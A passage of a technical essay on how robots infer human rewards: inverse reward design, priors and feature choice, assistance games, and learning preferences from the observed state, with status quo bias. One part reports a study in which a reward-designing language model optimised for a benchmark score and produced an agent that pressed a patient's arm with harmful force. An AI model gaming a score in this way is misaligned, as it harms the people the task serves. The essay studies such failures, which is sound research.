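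The two harder conditions had no indicator for lava. Each type of terrain instead produced noisy 50-dimensional observations, and the designer, who had forgotten that lava might exist, valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one of these conditions, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 raw observations of these three terrains. The results were much like those in the simpler conditions, and the cautious robot again avoided the lava. Many reward functions that fit the three known terrains equally well gave very different values to observations of lava, and the lowest of these values was low enough to keep the robot away.

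In the other version, the designer trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and then attached rewards to the labels. All the methods did worse. The literal robot was more likely to go wrong because there was a good chance that the classifier would mistake at least one lava square for the target. The cautious robot also had a harder problem, because it had to infer a reward from squares that the classifier had already sorted into familiar types, and a lava square labelled "target" gives it little reason for doubt.

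The experiment shows that the posterior can make a robot avoid terrain that its designer never thought about, even without a feature for that terrain. It is weaker evidence that the robot understands the designer. In the simpler conditions, the researchers drew the proxy at random, so no designer had tried to write a good one. New terrain was also always bad, and the measure didn't count how often the robot reached its target. A robot that avoided everything new, or never moved at all, would have scored perfectly.

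### Evidence or baseline

We could describe the training environment as evidence about what the designer considered, or as a baseline that makes the robot treat anything new as dangerous. Lavaland can't distinguish them, because both predict that the robot will avoid lava.

The equations fit the first description better, at least for the robot's beliefs. Without lava in training, the posterior on lava is just the prior, under which lava needn't be bad. Seeing lava behind a wall in training wouldn't reassure the robot either, though it might if the environment were only a record of what is normal.

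A method that uses the same likelihood without any caution also supports this description. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate proxy for each training environment. The robot interprets each proxy in relation to its environment, so it learns nothing from a weight on grass if the designer wrote it for a map without grass. It then combines the proxies into one posterior and plans with the mean, so it has no incentive to avoid novelty and uses the training environments only as evidence. In user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, this took people 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Some of the improvement may come from the task itself, since participants also found it much easier to write one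 proxy at a time. But the advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, which is where knowing what the designer was looking at should matter most.

Risk-averse planning changes this, because it penalizes differences from the reference most heavily where the robot is least sure of the reward. Training reduces the uncertainty about dirt and grass but not about lava, so the penalty falls mainly on lava. A designer could have written such a penalty by hand, using a list of the terrain in the training maps as the baseline.

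The penalty also applies to good things, such as the giant pot of gold, and Krakovna and colleagues raise this as an objection to the method. Suppose the four-step route crosses a strange object that is worth 100 with a probability of 99% and −10 otherwise. This route is worth about 95 on average, and the detour is worth −6. A planner that considers only the worst case compares −14 with −6 and takes the detour. The robot is ignorant because its training environment contained neither gold nor lava. But ignorance alone gives it no more reason to avoid unfamiliar things than to seek them out, and it avoids them because it plans for the worst case.

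The two descriptions differ more clearly if every training route crosses one square of lava. As evidence, this leaves the weight on lava open. But if the planner uses the training feature counts as its zero point, one square of lava becomes normal. Suppose the weight could be either +10 or −10. A path without lava then has a worst case 10 points below the reference, and a path with one square matches it exactly. The training environment is clearly acting as a baseline here, and a poor one, because it makes the cautious robot go out of its way to cross lava even though nobody has indicated that lava is good.

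### When the robot is wrong about what the designer considered

All of this assumes that the robot knows which environments the designer had in mind. He and Dragan point out that there may be as many available environments as scenes in a driving dataset of several million miles, too many for any designer to test. Designers start with a few, find a failure, add that case and revise the reward. The robot may have the whole dataset but not know which parts anyone examined.

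Suppose the lava map is in the dataset but the designer never looked at it, and her proxy gives lava a weight of 0. The proxy takes the four-step route on that map. A robot that assumes she checked the result will conclude that she approved of it, and its probability that lava is harmful will fall to 1 in 2,600. Worst-case planning is unlikely to help, because a planner that draws 100 reward functions from this posterior has about a 4% chance of including one in which lava is harmful. The opposite mistake is less serious. If she did check the map and was happy with the route over lava, a robot that doesn't know this keeps its probability at 0.5 and wastes two steps on a detour.

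A robot can be just as wrong about the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studied this with demonstrations in grids with lava. A simulated person chose the best path from a limited set, and the robot assumed that the person had chosen from a different set. The error was typically harmless, with a median regret of zero in every condition. But average regret was 2.06 when the robot overlooked some of the person's real options and imagined a better one that the person didn't have, compared with 0.23 when it imagined a better option but included all the real ones. In one bad case, the person had only poor paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other path that the robot considered was shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person liked long paths and lava.

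Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people had many options. For environments, however, the calculation above suggests that the robot should assume the designer considered few, unless it has a record of which ones she tested. Both policies tend to leave the robot less certain about the reward. The drawback is that a less certain robot also passes up more pots of gold.

A more basic problem arises if the proxy isn't good even in the training environment. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts to write a reward for a small grid in which an agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote rewards that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy for the reward differed significantly from what the expert wanted. For example, a reward can value quenched thirst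 so highly that the agent does best to stay by the water and drink. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for treating a written reward as an observation instead of a definition. The results do support that, but they also cast doubt on the assumption that the observation is reliable in training.

This is partly because 68% of the experts had fitted their reward to a particular learning algorithm or its settings. An imperfect learner may behave well with a reward whose best policy is bad. If the robot later works out the best policy for the same reward, it will infer that the designer wanted behaviour she never saw. The robot's inference therefore has to account for the algorithm she used as well as the maps.

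The designer may not be a person. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent with it and revises it after seeing the results. Many of these methods choose between reward functions by the agent's benchmark score. In one simulated task, a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Inverse reward design would treat the final reward function as evidence that its designer approved of this behaviour in training. That is roughly true if the designer is a process that uses only the score. The robot would then infer what the benchmark rewards, which in this case isn't what the patient wants.

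## What the prior and the choice of features fix

If no training map contains lava, a robot's posterior over the weight on lava is usually the same as its prior. The designer has to decide whether to include a feature for lava and then choose that prior. These choices determine how the robot treats whatever the evidence leaves open, which is much of the purpose of a baseline.

### Why a prior mean of zero is not neutral

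In the room with the vase, the direct path breaks the vase but saves two steps, each worth 1. A risk-neutral robot with no evidence about vases compares that saving with the prior mean of the weight on broken vases. If the mean is −1, as in the earlier example, the robot breaks the vase. If it is −3, the robot takes the detour. If it is 0, the robot ignores the vase and takes the shorter path. If it is +3, the robot will go two steps out of its way to break a vase.

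A prior centred on zero is a substantive assumption about people, even though it favours neither liking nor disliking unfamiliar things. Under this prior, a risk-neutral robot expects no loss on average from disturbing anything unmentioned, so it would smash a thousand unfamiliar objects to save one step. Most of us would expect some of those objects to matter to somebody, and few people to be glad they were gone, so the assumption is probably false.

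One repair is to give the prior a negative mean, so that unknown changes look slightly bad. This works when the feature is the number of broken vases, because that choice of feature already encodes which direction is worse. If the feature is instead the number of open windows, a negative mean gives the robot a reason to leave closed windows closed, but also a reason to close the open ones. A positive mean does the reverse. Because reward is linear in the number of open windows, no weight on that number rewards the robot for leaving the windows as they are.

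The designer could get that result with a different feature, the number of windows whose position has changed, and a negative mean on its weight. But this feature includes a baseline, because to compute it the robot needs to know each window's position when the robot arrived, or the position the window would have had without the robot. Amodei and colleagues saw the same difficulty in a prior against random changes.

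### When caution means acting

A pessimistic prior can favour acting over leaving things alone. In the factory example from Brown and colleagues, the risk-neutral agent never replaced parts, while the most risk-averse one always replaced them in the oldest machines. The agents had no demonstrations, so this difference came entirely from the prior and the planning rule.

Each machine ages through four states. The cost of replacing its parts has a normal distribution, while the cost of doing nothing has a gamma distribution, with a low average and a long tail of high costs that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior and measured risk by the worst 1% of cases. Agents that gave those cases some weight did slightly worse on average but avoided most of the very large losses.

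In a simpler version, doing nothing costs 0 with a probability of 99% and 100 otherwise, while replacing parts always costs 5. Doing nothing costs 1 on average, so the risk-neutral agent does nothing. In the worst 1% of cases, doing nothing costs 100, so the cautious agent replaces the parts. If we swap the two cost distributions, the cautious agent does nothing and the risk-neutral agent replaces the parts.

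This example supports the view that an agent does not need a baseline. A penalty measured from inaction would count replacing parts as a side effect and give the agent a reason to let the machines wear out. The prior can represent the danger of neglect, but somebody has to know about that danger. Brown and colleagues suggest that the prior could come from historical data or from learning on similar tasks. A factory probably has repair records, but a household robot may have nothing comparable for an object it has never seen. For cases without a good prior, they point to statistical methods that limit the harm a wrong one can do.

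They also compare a self-driving car that meets a strange object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a strange pattern on the floor. Neither machine has any evidence about the new thing. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the vacuum cleaner can be much less cautious. The designer can put this difference into the prior or the degree of risk aversion, but either way it comes from what the designer knows about roads and floors.

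### What the features leave out

A prior over weights covers only the features the robot has. Suppose the robot knocks over a lamp on its way to the door. Its features are reaching the door, steps taken and vases broken, and the fallen lamp changes none of them. For any weights, the robot's total reward is therefore the same whether or not the lamp falls, so its average and worst-case rewards are the same too. No planning rule can make this robot careful with lamps, however unsure it is of the reward. If Alice walks around the lamp, the robot can only treat her extra steps as a mistake.

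The planner's caution also depends on how the features divide up the world. Suppose a path would break four vases, and each reward weight has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. If a single feature counts broken vases, the reward for breaking all four has a mean of −4 and a variance of 4² = 16. If each vase has its own feature and the weights are independent, the mean is still −4, but the variance is 4. A planner that subtracts the variance penalizes the same path much more under the first description.

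Splitting a feature can also change the average. The penalty for smashing a table is 1 if the designer counts it as one object, and 5 if the designer counts a top and four legs. Splitting can limit what the robot learns, too. If all vases share one feature, the robot can learn about all of them by watching Alice walk around one, but if each vase has an independent feature, it learns only about that vase. Merging features can hide harmful changes. If a feature counts the ornaments on a shelf, its value stays the same when the robot replaces a family photograph with a china dog.

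Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a more serious version of this problem. They don't expect inverse reward design to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They write that if the lava maps had represented terrain by its red, green and blue values, the hypothesis space would probably not have contained such an approximation.

The colours in their drawings show why. The target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red, and on a screen pure yellow is full red plus full green. If reward is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, the target must be worth exactly as much as lava and grass together, so no weights can make the target good while making both lava and grass bad.

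Now suppose the robot learns, on maps without lava, that the target is worth +1 and grass is worth −0.2. The weight on green must be −0.2, so the weight on red must be 1.2. The robot concludes that lava is worth 1.2, more than the target. Risk-averse planning doesn't help, because every reward function that fits the evidence gives lava the same value. The robot in the actual experiment could be cautious because, with 50 values per square, reward functions that fit the evidence could give lava different values.

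### What else the person could have done

The likelihood contains a comparison of its own. To learn from what a person did, the agent has to assume what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback in this way. The person chooses an option c from a set C, and a grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of the choice is then

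P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The table gives four of their examples:

| What the person does | Assumed alternative | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two trajectories | Picking the other | The two trajectories |
| Demonstrates a task | Any other trajectory | The demonstration and everything else possible |
| Switches the robot off | Leaving it on | Standing still from now on and carrying on |
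| Punishes the robot | Rewarding it | What the person expected and what the robot did |

The third row contains something close to an inaction policy. If Alice switches the robot off while it is carrying a tray of glasses, the robot learns that standing still with the tray is better than continuing. She may have wanted it to put the tray down, but that wasn't among the options. This default affects only how the robot interprets the switch, whereas a baseline in a penalty would give it a general reason to stand still.

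Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may be wrong about the set of options a person chose from, which it never sees. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In one of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people naturally might. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava but ended elsewhere, so it learned a very inaccurate reward.

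Even a complete list of options can mislead the robot if it counts nearly identical options separately. In the earlier example, seeing Alice take one detour raised the probability that she cares about vases from 0.10 to 0.48. Suppose the robot distinguishes ten detours of the same length that differ by a few centimetres. The usual model now predicts that an indifferent Alice will take one of them about 58% of the time instead of 12%, so seeing her do so raises the probability only to 0.16. Her behaviour and her possible preferences are the same as before. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) avoids this distortion in a block-building task by treating placements that differ only in position or compass direction as a single action.

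A person may also do something that isn't on the robot's list. Freedman and colleagues say that the robot should then fall back on "some safe baseline policy". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac expect that the robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. Both answers partly support those who want a designer to state a default openly, since the robot needs one when it can't trust its own inference.

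### Preferences and mistakes

So far, the robot has assumed that people choose good options more often than bad ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether the robot could learn this from people's behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

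For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed policy. Suppose Alice always walks around vases. She may dislike breaking them and plan well, or she may love breaking them and always pick her worst option. She may also have no preferences and walk that way out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her in more rooms doesn't help tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even when a robot knows the person's policy perfectly.

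Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and they find two problems. One is that absurd pairs are among the simplest. Any pair that reproduces Alice's policy must contain the information in that policy, and an absurd pair needs hardly anything more. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

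A pair that people would find reasonable must also specify her biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would have to say how much stronger. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes reasonable pairs more complex than absurd ones. They present this as a conjecture, based partly on the fact that people disagree about what is rational.

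The other problem doesn't depend on that conjecture. If we reverse the sign of Alice's reward and have the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, her behaviour stays the same. The program needs only two minus signs, so it is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite. (A designer could invent a programming language in which the right pair is very short, but would have to know the right pair to do so.)

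The same reversal works in the usual model of a single choice, where probabilities depend on β times the reward. Weights w with reliability β predict the same choices as weights −w with reliability −β. If the prior treats the two as equally likely, they remain equally likely after any amount of evidence, and the average of each weight stays at zero. The risk-neutral robot would then break vases to save a step even after years of watching Alice avoid them. Designers prevent this by requiring β to be positive.

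This kind of ambiguity is common in science, but it matters more for a robot that acts on the reward it infers. A physicist can also move information between the laws of nature and the starting conditions without changing the predictions, and correct predictions are often all a physicist needs. A robot that has Alice's reward backwards predicts her perfectly but breaks vases when it acts on her behalf.

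Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that robots need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that cannot be learned from observation alone. They add that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong.

### Where recent assistance games get their priors

The assistant in an assistance game doesn't know the human's reward function, so it needs a prior over possible goals. Recent systems get this prior from very different sources.

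Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write it by hand. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes together, and two blocks are already in place. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational person who wanted the first shape would always do this, and one who wanted the second would do it half the time. If the robot's prior on the first shape is b, its posterior is therefore 2b/(1 + b).

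With b = 0.3, the posterior is only about 0.46, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human starts with a block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also completes the wrong shape. Whenever the prior on the wrong shape is above two thirds, the human cannot prevent the mistake. The robot can avoid it by assuming that the human chooses moves partly to communicate with it. A block at the side then indicates the first shape, and in the limit of a perfectly rational human the robot becomes certain of that shape. So the prior dominates only under a particular model of the human.

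In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) take their prior from data. Their assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each training goal is a house that a study participant made when asked to build any house they liked, in some cases scaled down to fit. A goal specifies the block at every position in the grid. A correct change earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, so removing something that the goal leaves in place loses a point even if the user never mentions it.

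A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly in this game. Most of the assistant's changes early in training were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. Inaction became its default without anyone specifying it. This happened because training failed, not because inaction was the best response to the prior. The researchers' own algorithm, which predicts the goal and then plans, built about 27% of the structure and cut the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158. It also helped 16 real participants, who rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average. But their target houses came from the same collection, so the study doesn't show how the assistant would respond to someone who wanted to build a maze.

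Two other systems rely on a language model. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the model proposes goals during a conversation, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. A shopper's goal might begin as cake ingredients and later include a vanilla cake for twelve with no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied, so a household robot that broke a vase while fetching a cup would lose no reward unless a goal concerned the vase. The language model can add goals that the user only implied, so the vase's safety depends on whether the model includes a goal to protect it.

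In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues acknowledge that a trustworthy prior may not be available. Their system uses a language model to suggest what the user might mean and to score how well each suggestion fits the conversation. They avoid using the model's own probabilities for the scores because typos and text length can affect them. On a household planning task, the system satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, versus 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

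The users were also language models, so the test gives little evidence of how well the suggestions match what real people want. The reward for an outcome in this system is never below zero, so a disastrous outcome counts as no worse than a useless one, apart from any penalty the user has set for wrong actions.

### When a prior is a baseline

A defender of the reward posterior can reply that every inference needs a prior. A doctor interpreting a test result has to know how common the disease is, and nobody would call that rate a baseline of the kind a side-effect penalty uses. If "baseline" covers every assumption, then everything that learns has one, and saying that this design has one is not a criticism of it.

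The word "baseline" is useful when it helps us predict what the agent will do. Suppose the vase is already broken when the robot arrives, and mending it would take two steps. A robot whose prior mean for broken vases is −3 will mend it. A robot with a penalty on departures from the starting state has no reason to, and may lose reward if it does. If we called the first robot's prior a baseline, we would wrongly expect it to leave the vase broken. The cautious agent in the factory acts on a belief that neglect can lead to very low reward, and it isn't staying close to any state or policy either.

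With the feature that counts changed windows, by contrast, a robot that arrives when two windows are open will try to keep those two open, and one that arrives when all of them are closed will try to keep them closed, even if people's preferences are the same in both cases. The state at arrival acts as a baseline, which leads to a familiar failure. If Alice opens a window, the robot has an incentive to close it.

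The assumption that people choose better than chance affects everything the robot learns, because without it the robot can't tell gains from losses. But it doesn't favour any particular state of the room, so calling it a baseline adds no information. The list of features doesn't favour a state either, but calling it a reference point is still informative, because we can tell from the list that the robot will take no care with the lamp.

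## The observed initial state: evidence of preferences or a bias toward the status quo

A robot that finds two windows open when it arrives could try to keep them open, which makes its starting state a baseline. It could also infer that someone probably opened them, and so learn something about what that person wants without having seen them do it. People have usually shaped the place where a robot starts work, so the state of that place is evidence about their reward function. Shah and colleagues based their 2019 method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), on this idea.

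This evidence is especially useful for avoiding side effects, because people rarely think to mention things that are already the way they like them. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a clean floor. People who wanted a dirty floor would have dirtied it, and people who didn't care would have walked across it in dirty shoes at some point. If the floor is still clean, they probably want it clean.

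### Simulating the past

Suppose Alice acted in a room for T steps before the robot arrived. The robot sees only the final state, s₀, and many different trajectories τ could have led there. To find the probability of s₀ for a given vector of reward weights w, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that end in s₀:

p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(τ | w)

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state, multiplied by the probability of each action Alice takes and of each state that follows. The robot therefore needs to know how the world works before it can learn anything about Alice.

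For her actions, the method assumes a noisily rational person:

π(a | s, w) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The main difference from the usual model of human choice is that Q(s, a) assumes Alice will keep acting in the same noisy way, rather than optimally. V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Shah and colleagues look for the weights that make s₀ most probable, using a Gaussian prior to keep the weights small. This gives a single reward function. They also describe a way to sample from the whole posterior, which would allow risk-averse planning, but it was slower and noisier in early experiments, so they didn't pursue it.

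*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method, as Deep RLSP, to larger environments. To improve its guess at the weights, the robot first simulates backwards from s₀ to work out what Alice must have done. It then starts from the earlier states it reached and simulates forwards what someone with the guessed weights would do. Finally, it raises the weights of features that are more common in the backward simulations and lowers the others. If the robot guesses that Alice likes broken vases, its forward simulations will contain broken vases, but its backward simulations won't, because the vase is intact in s₀. The robot therefore lowers the weight on broken vases.

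### What an indifferent person would have left behind

When all the guessed weights are zero, the forward simulation describes a person who cares about nothing and acts at random. The robot first changes its guess based on how Alice's likely past differs from what this indifferent person would have done. An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it only because someone who didn't care might have broken it.

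Suppose an indifferent person breaks the vase with probability 0.05 per step, and a person who cares never does. The probability that an indifferent person leaves it intact for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If the robot starts with even odds that Alice cares, seeing the vase intact after 20 steps raises that probability to 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. After 100 steps, the probability that an indifferent person would have left it intact is about 0.006, and the probability that Alice cares is about 0.99. If nobody passes near the vase, both kinds of people leave it intact and the probability that Alice cares stays at 0.5.

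This evidence can make a robot careful even if it is risk-neutral and has no penalty on change. The robot in the earlier examples initially assigned a probability of 0.10 to Alice's weight on broken vases being −10, and it broke the vase to save two steps. If it knows that the vase has stayed intact for 16 steps near Alice, the probability rises to just over 0.20. The average penalty is then slightly more than 2, so the robot takes the detour.

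However, the robot's conclusion depends on how often it assumes an indifferent person would break the vase. If the assumed probability is 0.01 per step instead of 0.05, then 20 steps with the vase intact raise the probability that Alice cares only to 0.55. If it is 0.20 per step, they raise it to 0.99. The indifferent person's assumed behavior is therefore a reference point. Like an inaction baseline, it requires the robot to imagine a world that didn't happen. Unlike that baseline, it concerns what a person might have done before the robot arrived, not what the robot might have left undone, and it affects the robot's beliefs instead of imposing a penalty.

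The robot also has to know what happens without anyone's effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a vase will become dusty under most reward functions, so dust reveals little about what Alice wants. A robot that believed vases stay clean unless someone dirties them would conclude that she had put effort into making this one dusty.

Jeon and colleagues treat the observed state as a choice among possible states. In their example, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. The carpet is untrodden, so people have presumably chosen to avoid it. Their formula differs slightly from the original because it averages the reward over the pasts that lead to each state instead of adding up the probabilities of those pasts. An indifferent person is then equally likely to choose any of the possible states. If the only two states are an intact vase and a broken one, the probability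 that Alice cares rises to about 0.67 whether the vase has survived 20 steps or 100, so the robot no longer learns from how long Alice had to break it.

### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grids. In most of them, the written reward left out something that Alice cared about. The robot added the weights it inferred to the written ones:

w_final = w_Alice + λ w_spec

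They compared this robot with one that followed only the written reward and with two that had explicit penalties. One penalty applied to any departure from the features of the starting state. The other, relative reachability, penalized the loss of reachable states compared with inaction. The researchers tuned the balance between the written reward and the rest for every method. The table records whether each robot did the right thing:

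| What the robot should do | Written reward only | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase in its path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Go on collecting apples | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train running, when the written reward asks for it | Yes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
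| Keep the train running, when the written reward omits it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The starting-state penalty gave its robot a reason to break the toy train, because it penalized changes in the train's position. The RLSP robot gave no weight to the train's position, because a preference about it would not have helped explain the observed state, but it gave a negative weight to broken trains.

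In the apple grid, the robot finds two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started, and the written reward is zero everywhere. A penalty on change can't give the robot a reason to pick more apples, but the RLSP robot infers that Alice wants apples in the basket and keeps picking them.

The battery grid tests whether a robot will make a change that people want. A toy train stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two spare batteries, and now there is one left and the train is still running. Both penalties count using up a battery as a side effect. The RLSP robot infers that Alice wants the train to run, so it puts in the last battery. It also infers that she dislikes having spare batteries, because a person with that preference would have behaved in almost the same way.

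In the last grid, the vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gives it almost no weight and breaks it. The robot's belief is reasonable, but it acts as if Alice doesn't care when it doesn't know whether she does. A robot that kept the whole posterior and planned for the worst case could go around the vase, but its designer would have to choose a zero point for the planner.

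The researchers designed these grids to show what the method can do, so we can't infer from the results how often it would work elsewhere. Alice really had been acting on her preferences, and the robot knew how the world worked and which features might matter. The apple and battery examples are good evidence that, under those conditions, the method can do something that a penalty on change cannot.

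### An unknown history

The robot in these tests knew where Alice had started, which a real robot usually wouldn't. When Shah and colleagues made every earlier state equally likely, the robot became less confident about some preferences, because it now had to consider pasts in which Alice had no chance to break the vase or in which the basket already contained an apple or two. It still behaved well in the first four grids. It also lost a mistaken preference for carpets, which it had acquired because most of the likely routes from Alice's known starting point crossed them.

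In the grid with the far-away vase, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. She might have started at the door that is now the robot's goal, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase. The robot therefore took the intact vase as a sign that she cared about it, and went around it.

But the robot got this evidence by assuming a journey that Alice never made. Suppose it instead thinks it equally likely that she spent 20 steps near the vase or was never near it. The robot's probability that she cares then rises from 0.5 to only 0.60, and it can't go above two thirds however long the vase survives. If Alice had not cared about vases, the robot would have seen the same room and wrongly reached the same conclusion.

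The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it stays unsure of what she wants, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a time, it becomes overconfident about what to leave alone. In the numerical example, a robot that assumes 100 steps when Alice has acted for only 20 puts the probability that she cares about the vase at 0.99 instead of 0.74.

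Overestimating how long Alice has been acting also makes the robot less willing to continue her work. If she picked only two apples in 100 steps, she can't have wanted them very much. And if she had 100 steps to look after the train, the observed state makes sense only if she waited until the 98th to put in a battery, which doesn't fit any reward function well. The overestimate therefore pushes the robot toward the status quo by strengthening its reasons to preserve things and weakening its reasons to change them.

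In these tests, a robot with the wrong time horizon at worst got the same results as it would have from the written reward alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside small grids, because people make long plans and a robot that considers only the last part of a plan may infer a bad reward.

RLSP also treats the observed state as the end of Alice's plan. If the robot arrives while she is painting her living room, it may infer that she likes her furniture piled up under a sheet. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, instead assume that the observer sees a person at a random point on the way to a goal. Their algorithm simulates backwards from the observed state to possible starting points and forwards to the goal. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and discarded those that missed the observed state, which took more than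 300,000 simulations per goal in a seven-by-seven grid. The new algorithm needs about ten for comparable results.

The algorithm's inferences about where someone is heading also match people's well. However, Chandra and colleagues infer goals, such as which of three gems a person is after, but not what the person would want to keep intact on the way.

Physical evidence could rule out some pasts. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) notes that many histories can produce scenes that look alike, and it uses heat and ultraviolet traces to tell them apart. These traces last for seconds or minutes after someone touches an object, so they might show that Alice has just moved the vase, but not that she has been walking around it for years.

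### Where the bias comes from

Shah and colleagues didn't test the inferred reward on its own, because they expected it to favour doing nothing. The robot assumes that Alice was pursuing her reward and ended up at s₀, so it will probably give s₀ the highest reward of any state. In his 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias".

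An example with a single open window shows how the bias arises. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice wants the window open, wants it closed or doesn't care. The weight on an open window is +10, −10 or 0 in these three cases, so its average is 0. The window was already open 100 steps ago. If Alice wanted it closed, she would have closed it with probability 0.05 at each step. Otherwise, she would have left it alone.

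The probability that Alice wants the window closed falls from a third to 0.003. The robot can't tell from the open window whether she likes it open or doesn't care, and each of these now has a probability of almost a half. The average weight on an open window therefore rises from 0 to about +5, even though Alice may never have thought about it.

For a risk-neutral robot, this has the same effect as a penalty of 5 for closing the window. The evidence rules out a preference for change but is consistent with both indifference and a preference for things as they are. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one depends on the evidence. It would be about 2.7 after only 20 steps, and 0 if the robot knew that Alice hadn't been in the room.

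Such a reward often conflicts with instructions, because people usually give a robot a task to change something. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward won't favour tidying it, but her instructions might. The weight λ settles such conflicts in the experiments, much as it does in an explicit penalty. Lindner and colleagues say in the Deep RLSP paper that there is no clear way to set this balance. They increased the weight on the inferred reward in their own grids until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they had chosen written rewards that they knew would lead to bad behaviour, which a designer normally wouldn't know.

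Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior on the written reward and letting the observed state adjust it. This looks more principled than adding the rewards, but it assumes that the written reward is probably close to the one Alice was pursuing before the robot arrived. If she wants the robot to change what she left behind, the two rewards will differ in predictable ways. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as adding the rewards. They suggest that a robot could instead separate Alice's own task, such as going to a door, from her preferences about what to leave intact, and keep only those preferences. It might do this by comparing several people with different tasks, since most of them would want the vase intact.

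In the dissertation, Shah proposes treating the problem as an assistance game, in which the state of the room gives the robot a prior that it can update as it interacts with Alice. The preference for the status quo is then an initial belief that she can correct.

Conflicting sources of reward information can be difficult to combine. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. If the robot is confident in both sources, every reward function makes either her statement or her behaviour very unlikely, and multiplying the probabilities will probably give a meaningless result. The paper's method simulates behaviour under the reward function from each source, mixes the two sets of behaviour in random proportions and infers a reward function from each mixture.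 The paper proves that following any of these inferred reward functions is at least as good, under the true reward, as following the worse of the original two.

Another test combined a written reward with one from RLSP. The robot found a cake in the kitchen and inferred a small positive reward for cakes. Its written reward also favoured cakes, and it baked another one with six of the seven methods compared. Because the two rewards agreed, this test doesn't show whether the methods can overcome a bias toward the status quo.

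The planner in these tests also had an explicit baseline because it used a decrease-only variant of attainable utility preservation. If a robot was unsure whether to make cake or toast, Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted it to prepare the dough, which both need, and then stop. The robot used the "do nothing" action as its reference point to decide when to stop.

### The observed state as a target

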